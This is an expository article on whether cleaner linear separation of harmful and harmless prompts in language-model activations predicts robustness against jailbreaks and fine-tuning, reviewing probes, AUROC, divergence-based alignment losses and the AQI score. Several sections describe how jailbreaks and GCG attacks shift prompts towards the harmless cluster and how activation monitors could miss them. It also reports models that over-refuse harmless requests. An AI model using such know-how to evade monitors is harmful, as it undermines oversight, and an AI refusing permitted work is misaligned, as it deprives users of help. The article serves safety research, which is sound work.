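# Does Cleaner Linear Separability of Harmful Content Mean a Model Is More Robustly Safe?

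## What linear separability and robust safety mean

Companies that build chatbots train their language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Users can get around these refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can also weaken the refusals. Researchers have found that harmful and harmless text produce different patterns of numbers inside these models, and that a classifier that draws a single flat boundary can often tell the two apart. This property is called linear separability. Some researchers take a cleaner split as a sign that a model's safety will hold up under attack, while others doubt that the split has much to do with the model's behaviour.

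The answer matters in practice because separation is cheap to measure and robustness is not. Measuring separation takes one pass of the model over a fixed set of prompts. Testing robustness usually means red-teaming, in which testers attack the model and examine its replies; in the automated form, one model writes the attacks, the model under test answers, and another judges the answers. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, compared an internal measure of separation with 21 red-teaming protocols comprising over 7,000 test cases. Across more than 40 models the two methods gave similar safety rankings, and the internal measure used less than 1% of the tokens and running time. (It follows how a model's internal states move over the course of a conversation and does not fit a flat boundary, so it supports the idea of separation in a broad sense only.)

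Behavioural tests can also miss vulnerabilities. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes a model whose refusals an output monitor could not distinguish from those of a safe model, although direct intervention on its internals exposed a vulnerability. If linear separability reliably indicated robustness, developers would have an easy way to check a model's internals as well as its replies. Otherwise, a good separability score could lead them to trust a model that fails under its first serious attack.

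### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector h for each token, called an activation or hidden state, which often has several thousand entries. Researchers commonly use the activation at the last token of a prompt because it can contain information from the whole prompt. *Skin-Deep* (2026), which proposes a geometric test for fragile safety training, found weak separation at the first token and much stronger separation at the last token or when activations were averaged over all tokens.

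A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on such activations while the model itself stays fixed. It computes the score

w·h + b,

which means that it multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A score above zero counts as harmful and a score below zero as harmless. The activations that score exactly zero form the flat boundary, and w points at right angles to it, towards greater predicted harm. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of what happens inside models during jailbreaks, the researchers trained one such probe per layer on 3,600 examples and checked it on 400 others. Accuracy was 76% at its lowest, in the shallow layers, and reached 93% in later ones.

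Only held-out data, meaning examples a probe never saw in training, can show that the probe has found a real pattern. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of around eight billion parameters, a flat boundary can fit any labelling of 4,097 points, barring unlucky alignments. A probe could therefore score perfectly on 3,600 training prompts even if their labels were random.

A simpler method, which needs no training, is to take the difference between the average activations of the harmful and harmless prompts. This difference-of-means direction is the usual way to obtain a harmfulness direction, the direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ. It need not match the w of a trained probe, because a probe can give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while a difference of means ignores that variation.

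Both methods show that information is decodable, that is, that a probe can read it. Whether the model uses the information is a separate matter, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the gap between the two a main limitation of the whole approach. The probe and the model learn separately, so a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's output. To find out whether information is used, researchers have to change it and watch what the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the common ways of doing so:

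- Steering adds a direction v to the activation during a run, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it.
- Activation patching copies activations, or one component of them, from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the behaviour follows.

Steering and ablation also define the refusal direction, as the direction that makes a model refuse when added and stops it refusing when removed. The definition of a harmfulness direction includes no such test.

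### How clean is the split?

Papers report separation in several ways. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen examples that fall on the correct side of the boundary. It depends on where the boundary sits and on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. Under the definition in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026), a probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A separation distance measures how far apart the two clusters lie relative to their spread.

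Accuracy can be low even when AUROC is high if all the scores shift together. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained probes on intact models and applied them unchanged to copies that a fine-tuning attack had damaged. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across six damaged models. But the scores had shifted, and even after the cutoff was reset using benign prompts, accuracy on four of the models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so labeling every prompt harmful would have given an accuracy of 0.67.

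A small worked example shows how AUROC and distance differ. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves along a single axis, with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance Δ apart. Draw one score from each curve and subtract. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2, so the harmful score is the higher one with probability

AUROC = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

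where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same formula for patients with and without a medical condition. A cutoff halfway between the means classifies a share Φ(Δ/(2σ)) correctly.

For the distance, take the Bhattacharyya distance, which is minus the logarithm of the overlap between two distributions. *The Perfect Marriage and Much More* (2016), a paper on distance measures, gives the general formula for two bell curves. It has one term for the difference in spread and another for the gap between the means. When the spreads are equal the term for spread vanishes, which leaves

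Bhattacharyya distance = Δ²/(8σ²).

| Gap between means (Δ) | Accuracy at the midpoint | AUROC | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.125 |
| 2σ | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.5 |
| 4σ | 0.977 | 0.998 | 2 |
| 6σ | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 4.5 |

Increasing the distance between harmful and harmless prompts from 4σ to 6σ hardly changes AUROC. A test with 100 prompts of each kind contains 10,000 harmful–harmless pairs. About 23 of them are ranked in the wrong order at 4σ, and the expected number at 6σ is about 0.1, so most tests at 6σ would give a perfect 1.0 and could not show any further improvement. It is less clear whether the extra distance is useful. One argument is that it acts as a margin, because an attack that pushes a typical harmful prompt along this axis must move it 3σ to reach the midpoint instead of 2σ. This assumes that attacks work by moving prompts along this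 axis, which is disputed.

Researchers who disagree about what separability shows do not always report the same measure. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat separation as an indicator of safety and use a distance in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, which plays down the significance of separability, uses AUROC. It compares aligned models, which were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, with the base models they came from, which were only pretrained on large amounts of text. The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944 and the aligned ones 0.946 to 0.976, and the paper describes the base models as separating the prompts almost as well. Under the bell-curve assumption, those scores correspond to Bhattacharyya distances of roughly 0.44 to 0.63 for the base models and 0.65 to 0.98 for the aligned ones, a rise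 of about half. The same data can therefore show a small difference in AUROC and a large one in distance, although the conversion is only a rough guide because real activations do not follow exact bell curves.

A large Bhattacharyya distance between two clusters does not guarantee that a flat boundary separates them. Two clusters with identical means but different spreads have a positive distance (about 0.26 on one axis if one standard deviation is three times the other), yet a linear score along that axis has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

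All of these figures also depend on which harmless prompts the researchers choose. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from the way a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. The method's AUROC fell when the harmless set changed from routine requests to the benign prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard test set for jailbreaks. Many of those prompts touch on sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story, without asking for anything forbidden. The paper does not use a linear probe, but the same problem affects probes, because any detector looks better than it is when it is tested on telling recipes from bomb-making. Two models' separation scores are comparable only if the prompts, the layer, the token position and the measure are the same.

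### What counts as robust safety

Here, a model is robustly safe if it keeps refusing harmful requests both when someone tries to make it comply and after further training. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with under a given attack. This rate varies by attack, so a model with a low rate against one family of jailbreaks may have a high rate against another.

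Fine-tuning needs a separate test because it changes the model rather than the prompt. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data but can also weaken refusals. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety training is prone to erosion even when the fine-tuning data seems innocuous. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could make the model less safe without meaning to.

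Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give a good example of testing at several stages in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They found cleaner separation when safety data entered pretraining earlier. They measured attack success in base models, in the same models after instruction training, and again after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for text to add to a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply.

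A low attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Suppose the two bell curves are 2σ apart and a model refuses every prompt that scores above some cutoff. Moving the cutoff down from the midpoint to the mean of the harmless cluster raises the share of harmful prompts refused from 84% to 98%, but it also raises the share of harmless prompts refused from 16% to 50%. The attack success rate improves even though the separation has not changed. To check for over-refusal, Sam and colleagues gave their models ordinary requests and had another language model sort the replies into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

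### Comparing models and comparing prompts

The claim that separation predicts safety can mean two things, and discussions often don't distinguish them. The cross-model prediction is that models with more separation have lower attack success rates. The cross-prompt prediction is that, within one model, the harmful prompts that succeed are those with activations near or inside the harmless cluster.

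Lin, Yang and colleagues' ranking of models bears on the cross-model prediction, as does Haldar and colleagues' finding that their separation measure correlates negatively with attack success. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) instead compares prompts within each model. For each attack on each model, the researchers drew a line from the centre of a set of plainly harmful prompts to the centre of a set of plainly harmless ones, then measured how far along it the jailbreak prompts had moved. On average, successful jailbreaks had moved farther towards the harmless side than failed ones, but these group averages don't show how well position predicts whether a particular prompt will succeed. The paper also reports that gemma-7b, which it describes as not explicitly aligned, separates the prompts less clearly than the Llama models do. This cross-model observation is logically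 independent of the result on successful jailbreaks.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It ran the same 50 queries in a default state and in five states based on the "Big Five" personality traits, and found that each state's average position along an internal axis closely tracked its attack success rate, though this comparison rests on only six averages. The researchers also fitted the axis to successful and failed jailbreaks, so it may not match the axis that separates harmful from harmless text.

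Either prediction could hold without the other. Suppose safety training widens the gap between clusters and separately strengthens refusal. Models with more safety training would then show more separation and fewer successful attacks, but within each model the successful jailbreaks might be spread evenly through the harmful cluster. Inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among groups is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Conversely, a prompt's position might determine whether it succeeds within every model, while differences in robustness between models come mostly from how strongly each one refuses prompts on the harmful side.

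The predictions also have different uses. A developer who wants to rank models or choose between training runs needs the cross-model prediction. The cross-prompt prediction matters for monitors that read activations while a model is running. If that prediction is correct, jailbreaks succeed by moving prompts into the harmless cluster, and a probe on the same axis will tend to miss the attacks that work. If successful jailbreaks instead stayed on the harmful side, a monitor could catch attacks that the model failed to refuse.

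Researchers hold three broad views of what linear separation shows about safety. Haldar and colleagues treat it as a sign of safety, because the training that makes a model refuse also pushes the clusters apart. A second view is that a clean split may reflect surface cues in the wording or information the model never acts on. Barez and colleagues list evaluating safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes. The third view is that safety depends on whether recognising harm leads the model to refuse. *HARC* (2026) develops this view by treating harmfulness and refusal as separate directions.

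## The case that cleaner separation marks a safer model

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must separate the two to some degree in its activations, because the prompt affects its reply only through those activations. If a question about bombs and a question about baking produced the same activations at every layer and token, the model would be equally likely to refuse either one.

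The argument also has a quantitative form. The gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts cannot exceed the total variation distance between the activations that the two kinds of prompt produce. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, it equals

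2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1.

If the means of the harmful and harmless clusters are 1σ apart, a model could refuse harmful prompts at most 38 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The limit rises to 68 points at 2σ and 95 at 4σ. A model whose clusters overlap heavily must comply with many harmful requests or refuse many harmless ones.

Like AUROC, the limit barely changes once separation exceeds 4σ, so it explains why very poor separation is dangerous but not why widening an already large gap should make a model safer. The limit also applies to everything inside the model that shapes the reply, taken together, so weak separation at one layer or along one axis does not prove a model unsafe.

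Supporters also want a wide gap between harmful and harmless representations because it may protect against attacks that nudge a harmful query's representation towards the harmless region. *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* proposes a fine-tuning method that widens the gap to counter these attacks. Lin and colleagues add that a model may refuse in a behavioural test because of brittle pattern matching rather than a robust grasp of what is harmful.

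### Why safety training might push the clusters apart

Haldar and colleagues give the most developed account of why separation and safety should go together. It concerns preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of replies to the same prompt and train it to favour the better one. Call the distribution of prompts with their preferred replies D⁺ and the distribution of prompts with their less-preferred replies D⁻. Training starts from a reference model π_ref and produces a new model π. For each prompt x and reply y, the implicit reward is

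r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

It is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if less likely. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference.

The argument starts from the claim that common training losses estimate a divergence, meaning a measure of how much two distributions differ. The clearest case is Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which uses the implicit reward as a classifier to tell preferred replies from less-preferred ones. If D⁺ and D⁻ were identical, the classifier could do no better than guess and the loss could not fall below ln 4. The more the distributions differ, the lower the loss can go. Haldar and colleagues show that its minimum is

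ln 4 − 2 × JS(D⁺, D⁻),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For another method, KTO, the minimum is 1 minus the total variation distance. They have only a bound for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and they argue that its implied divergence follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out when the two distributions are far apart. In that region, DPO would respond only weakly to further differences.

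They also propose a loss of their own, KLDO, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

−E₊[r] + ln E₋[exp(r)],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over D⁺ and D⁻. Its minimum is −KL(D⁺‖D⁻). The total variation distance cannot exceed 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, but the KL divergence has no upper limit. Haldar and colleagues chose it because it is the most sensitive to large differences.

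The next step describes the model that minimises such a loss. Let R(x, y) be the probability of a prompt–reply pair under D⁺ divided by its probability under D⁻. The optimal model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × h(R(x, y)) / Z(x),

where h never decreases as R rises and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a loss of BCO's type, h(R) is R raised to the power 1/β. Replies that are commoner among the preferred examples gain probability at the expense of the rest.

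The training data determines how much this depends on whether the prompt is harmful. In compliance–refusal data, the preferred reply to a harmful prompt refuses and the less-preferred reply complies, and the reverse holds for harmless prompts. In ordinary preference data, both replies may comply and one may simply be better written. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model refuses half of all prompts. If refusals make up 90% of the preferred replies to harmful prompts and 10% of the less-preferred ones, then R is 9 for refusing and 1/9 for complying. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by 81, which raises the refusal rate from 50% to 99%. For harmless prompts, the shares are reversed and the refusal rate falls to 1%. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the refusal rates would be 69% for harmful prompts and 31% for harmless ones.

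In this example, someone who saw only whether the model refused could guess whether a prompt was harmful with 99% accuracy under the first dataset and 69% under the second. Haldar and colleagues prove more generally that, at the optimum, the model implicitly assigns the correct safety label to a prompt with probability above one half, and that this probability is at least as high with compliance–refusal data as with ordinary preference data.

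That result is about the probabilities of replies, which a language model computes from its activations. Its last layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the entries of the final activation, so the difference between any two tokens' scores is a linear function of that activation. If a model starts its refusals with "I" and its compliant answers with "Sure", a flat boundary at the last layer separates the prompts it tends to refuse from those it tends to answer. If the model has learned to refuse the right prompts in this way, those prompts must be linearly separable from the rest at that layer.

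This argument is persuasive when prompts resemble the training data and the model is close to the optimum. Jailbreaks are usually disguised and atypical, and the theorem gives no guarantee about them. In the theorem, separation is also a consequence of learning to refuse, and the proof doesn't require the gap between clusters to cause the refusals.

### How strongly separation correlates with attack success

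To test the theory, Haldar and colleagues trained five models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO. They measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the activations of safe and harmful prompts and compared it with attack success. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of two Qwen models in this line of work.

| Training method | Bhattacharyya distance | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD-Bench |
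|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% |

On SALAD-Bench, greater distance goes with lower attack success in every row, but on AdvBench, KLDO beats BCO despite having a smaller distance. KLDO has the best average rank across all five models (1.4 out of 4), followed by BCO (1.6), with DPO last (3.8).

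The correlation between distance and attack success on SALAD-Bench was −0.82 (p < 0.001), so distance accounted for about two thirds of the variation in attack success. Its correlation with a broader robustness score was 0.70. When Haldar and colleagues first released the paper in February 2025, they described the distance as an indicator of resilience to jailbreaks; in the published version, they call it an indicator of model safety. The earlier, narrower description is closer to the stronger correlation, the one with attack success.

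The comparison of datasets also matched the theory's prediction. With KLDO, using compliance–refusal data instead of ordinary preference data raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's distance from 3.34 to 9.19 and its overall robustness score from 61 to 92. For a Llama 3.2 model, the same change raised the distance from 4.53 to 5.75 and robustness from 31 to 95. Llama gained far less separation than Qwen but more robustness, which suggests that the new data helped in some way that the distance did not capture.

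The DPO model with a Bhattacharyya distance of 4.10 complied with 59% of the SALAD-Bench attacks. If the clusters are bell curves with equal spread, that distance puts them about 5.7σ apart, far enough for a midpoint cutoff to classify 99.8% of prompts correctly. Although this conversion is rough and attack prompts may land in a different place from plain harmful prompts, poor separation of plain prompts is unlikely to explain most of the model's failures.

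The p-value also calls for some caution because it is calculated as if each data point were an independent model. The data points include several trained versions of the same five models, and versions of the same model share a pretraining history, which could affect both separation and robustness.

A more serious objection is that safety training may cause both separation and robustness, which would then correlate even if separation had no effect on refusals. Haldar and colleagues point out that base models have overlapping clusters and are less robust, while every training method increases separation to some degree. (The overlap is only partial, since base models can already separate harmful prompts quite well.) Comparing base and aligned models can't show whether separation causes robustness, because the two differ in everything that safety training changed. Their theory fits a common cause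 at least as well as it fits separation causing refusals, because it derives both the refusals and the separation from the same optimum.

If clean separation and refusals share a common cause, developers can still use separation to rank models, provided that the link holds for the models in question. This becomes risky when they start to select or train models for separation itself, because they could then increase it without getting the refusals that used to come with it.

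### A closer comparison within one model

A later paper on training methods allows a better test, although its purpose was different. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) extended the divergence theory to reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above average. For their safety experiments, they trained 22 versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nine learned from preference data, seven from reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and six from a mixture. All 22 had some alignment training, so differences between base and aligned models don't affect the comparison.

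The base model's Bhattacharyya distance was 2.48, and the trained versions ranged from 4.02 to 18.04. In the published figures, the correlation between distance and attack success is about −0.78 for GCG attacks and −0.75 for SALAD-Bench. Differences between the three kinds of training do not seem to explain all of it, because the SALAD-Bench correlation also appears within each kind. It is about −0.92 among the preference-trained versions, −0.63 among the reinforcement-learning versions and −0.59 among the mixtures. These groups are small, and one loss may teach refusal better than another and also happen to increase separation. Still, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of base models with aligned ones. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also found that robustness to jailbreaks correlates with how models represent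 refusal and harmful tokens internally.

There are some large exceptions. Two of the reinforcement-learning versions had nearly the same distance, 6.31 and 6.44, but attack success on SALAD-Bench was 17% for one and 70% for the other. Over-refusal might explain the lower rate. Haldar, Mei and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning with a learned reward can produce models that refuse indiscriminately, such as a smaller model that refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. A model like that can resist attacks with very little separation. Their utility tests covered knowledge, instruction following and reasoning, but did not directly measure how often each version refused harmless prompts, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

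The same paper's robustness score includes separation, the indicator being tested, so the score can't be used as evidence that separation predicts robustness. It averages the Bhattacharyya distance (rescaled to run from 0 to 100), resistance to each of the two attacks, and accuracy at recognising toxic text. One mixed-training version scored 81.1 and one preference-trained version scored 80.6. The mixed-training version had the larger distance, 18.04 against 14.34, but it complied with 30% of the SALAD-Bench attacks, compared with 9% for the preference-trained version, and it also did worse against GCG. Without the distance, the mixed-training version would average about 75 and the preference-trained version about 82, which would reverse their order.

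### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Refusals*, where they consider a model's internal geometry a better guide than its replies to whether it is aligned. Their Alignment Quality Index (AQI) is a single score for how tightly safe and unsafe examples each cluster and how far apart the clusters are.

The calculation starts with a weighted average of each example's activations over all layers. The researchers learn the layer weights by rewarding distance between safe and unsafe examples, without changing the model itself. They then combine two standard measures of cluster quality:

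AQI = λ × (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI,

with λ set to 0.5 by default. XBI, the Xie–Beni index, is the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its own cluster, divided by the squared distance between the centres. CHI, the Calinski–Harabasz index, divides the scatter between clusters by the scatter within them and multiplies the result by (n − k)/(k − 1), for n points in k clusters. A higher AQI means compact clusters that lie far apart.

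Borah and colleagues present XBI as a measure of local compactness and CHI as a measure of global dispersion. For two clusters of equal size, however, the formulas reduce to the same quantity. Write s for the squared distance between the centres divided by the average squared distance to a point's own centre. Then

1/XBI = s and CHI = s × (n − 2)/4.

With 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, the CHI term is about 250 times as large as the XBI term, so AQI is almost entirely CHI before normalisation to the reported 0-to-1 scale. AQI therefore resembles the Bhattacharyya distance for clusters of equal spread, since both compare a squared gap with a variance, but AQI counts variation in every direction, including variation unrelated to harm.

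The examples come from LITMUS, a dataset that Borah and colleagues built from 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The safe prompts are from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and the unsafe ones are from collections of harmful requests, moderated content and hate speech. A typical safe prompt is a question about which planet is called the Red Planet, while a typical unsafe one is a request for ways to launder money without detection. The two sets differ in genre as well as harmfulness. A model that represented trivia questions differently from requests for practical help would get a good AQI even if it didn't represent harmfulness at all. The researchers acknowledge that topic and vocabulary can produce spurious clusters. A fairer safe set would include harmless requests on similar topics, such as how to report money laundering or how to move savings abroad legally.

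To validate the index, it was compared with two behavioural scores on four variants of Llama-2-Chat 7B. One score, G-Eval, uses GPT-4 to rate replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other uses a language model to judge which replies people would prefer.

| Variant of Llama-2-Chat 7B | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on OpenAssistant conversations | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
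| Reinforcement learning on helpful–harmless data | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning on general data without safety examples | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The DPO model again, with red-teaming prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The scores agree closely, but the table covers only three models, because the last of its four rows is the DPO model with harder prompts. An unrelated score would put three models in the same order one time in six. The two behavioural scores also mix safety with general quality, and neither measures how often attacks succeed. The table is some evidence that AQI follows the judged quality of replies in one model family, but very little evidence that it predicts resistance to attack.

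The results are more interesting where AQI and behaviour disagree. Borah and colleagues fine-tuned the DPO model on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while G-Eval went from 0.83 to 0.82 and the judge score from 0.80 to 0.79. They interpret this as an early warning of damage that behavioural tests missed. That is plausible, since benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But confirming it would have required attacking the model before and after fine-tuning, or training it until its behaviour got worse, and they report neither. The fine-tuning may instead have changed how the model represents exam questions and chat requests, which would alter AQI on LITMUS without making the model any less safe.

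In another experiment, behaviour changed while AQI stayed nearly flat. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. When it rose from 0.2 to 1.0, G-Eval dropped from 0.82 to 0.42 and the judge score from 0.83 to 0.50, but AQI only moved from 0.84 to 0.81. Borah and colleagues count this stability as a strength. It is useful to a developer comparing two versions of a model, who would not want the result to depend on a sampling setting. But people who use the model at a temperature of 1.0 receive the worse replies, and if part of the drop in G-Eval reflects more harmful answers, AQI fails to detect a real loss of safety.

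Borah and colleagues also added hedges such as "for educational use only" to unsafe requests. G-Eval rose from 0.32 to 0.81, but AQI rose only from 0.34 to 0.42, and they conclude that the behavioural scores had missed a problem. In all three experiments, they trust AQI when the scores disagree. They infer hidden damage when AQI falls but behaviour holds steady, and noise in the behavioural scores when behaviour worsens but AQI holds steady. An outside measure, such as the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, could have shown which score was right. They recommend AQI as a complement to behavioural audits.

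### Comparing different families of models

AQI is also limited as a way to rank models from different families. Borah and colleagues caution that a score of 0.70 in one family may not mean the same as 0.70 in another, because the number of layers and the typical size of activations differ. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *DeepSight*, with a toolkit that combines safety benchmarks with measurements of a model's internals.

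The researchers report that Mistral-Small-24B has a separation score of only 1.89 and connect this with its result of 26.74% on Flames, one of their safety benchmarks. From this they conclude that the model's safe and harmful clusters overlap heavily and that low separability leads to systematic failures of defence. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether 26.74% is an attack success rate or a safety rate. The accompanying chart labels it as attack success, but that would mean the model resisted almost three quarters of the attacks, which doesn't fit the claim of systematic failure. It is more likely a safety rate, because the paper's other benchmark percentages are safety rates and a failure rate of about 73% would fit the researchers' description of the model's performance as poor.

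The separation score is a bigger problem because it measures the distance between the centres of the two clusters without adjusting for their spread. If a model's activations were all a thousand times larger, the score would be too, but accuracy, AUROC and Bhattacharyya distance would stay the same. A distance of 1.89 is large for clusters 0.1 wide and negligible for clusters 50 wide, so the score alone cannot show that Mistral's clusters overlap.

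Zhang and colleagues also argue that too much separation does harm. Gemma-3-27B had a separation score of 2,998.57, more than 1,500 times as high as Mistral's, but reached only 71.93% on SALAD-Bench and 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of spotting false medical statements. They suggest that such a wide gap leaves the model with too little detail near the boundary to judge difficult cases. However, a difference in activation scale between the Gemma and Mistral families could produce the same numbers, and errors about medical facts have no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests.

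Another measurement in the toolkit also supports the separation view. It estimates how compactly a model encodes safe and unsafe behaviour in distinct subspaces, or separate sets of directions in activation space. Qwen2.5-72B scored 951.76 on this measure and had a safety rate of 86.97% on the HarmBench attack benchmark. InternLM3-8B scored 285.37, and Zhang and colleagues describe its defences as less stable. The two models also differ ninefold in size, so separation is only one of several possible explanations. In a test of over-refusal, InternLM3-8B rejected 81% of harmful requests but accepted fewer harmless ones than other models did. This is what we would expect from a model that separates the two kinds of request poorly, although one example is weak evidence of a general pattern.

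## The case that decodable information may go unused

The correlations between separation and attack success do not show whether separation between harmful and harmless prompts causes a model to refuse or only accompanies the cause. A probe cannot settle this, because its score depends only on the activations and labels, not on the model's replies. Critics of probing therefore ask for separate evidence that the model uses the information a probe decodes.

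### Separating random labels

The reason a probe can fit even random labels perfectly is that it has so many numbers to adjust: in d dimensions, d weights and one constant. To fit it to n prompts, set y to +1 for each harmful prompt and −1 for each harmless one, and look for values that satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every prompt i. These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, a solution exists whatever the labels are. General position here means that none of the activations is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one, according to *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021).

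In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many labellings remain separable as the number of points grows. For N points and a boundary with a constant term, *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives the count as Cover(N, d + 1), which is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the chance that random labels are separable. The chance is 1 up to d + 1 points and exactly one half at 2(d + 1). In 4,096 dimensions the halfway mark comes at 8,194 prompts, and the drop around it is abrupt: a flat boundary can fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 prompts but only about 1% of labellings of 8,400.

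Random labels may be harder to separate on real activations. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and that the limit then depends on the dimensions those structures span. If all the activations lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace, the halfway mark would fall to 202 prompts, and random labels on 600 prompts would almost never be separable. But tiny departures from the subspace are enough to restore general position, so a perfect training score remains hard to interpret.

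Testing on held-out prompts avoids the problem, because a boundary fitted to random labels gets only about half of new prompts right. The number of prompts a study needs is less clear. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) calculate that about 40,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions are enough to make it nearly certain that a probe's accuracy is within 0.05 of the best possible probe's. But they multiply the number of weights by the number of values each weight can take, when they should raise the number of values to the power of the number of weights. With that correction, the same bound requires about 73 million examples.

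Guarantees of this kind cover the worst case and are too pessimistic to guide practice. A researcher can measure a particular probe's accuracy by testing it on held-out prompts. A score of 93% on 400 independent prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, whatever the dimension of the space.

### When the probe does the work

A good held-out score makes a fluke unlikely, but the probe may still have learned the task itself from simpler information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task by assigning each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe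 could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Most words recur in the held-out sentences, so the probe can use the memorised labels there too.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

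The more powerful probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so nearly all of its extra capacity helped only with memorising. This favours linear probes, although they also memorise a good deal, reaching 71% accuracy on arbitrary labels.

Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe did better on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there. A comparison of two chatbots could go wrong in the same way if harmful content separated more cleanly in one only because certain words or topics were easier to identify.

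Control tasks are harder to design for harmful prompts. The label belongs to the whole prompt, and each prompt usually appears only once, so probes trained on random labels would learn nothing that applies to the test prompts and would all score about 50% on them. Belinkov similarly writes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences.

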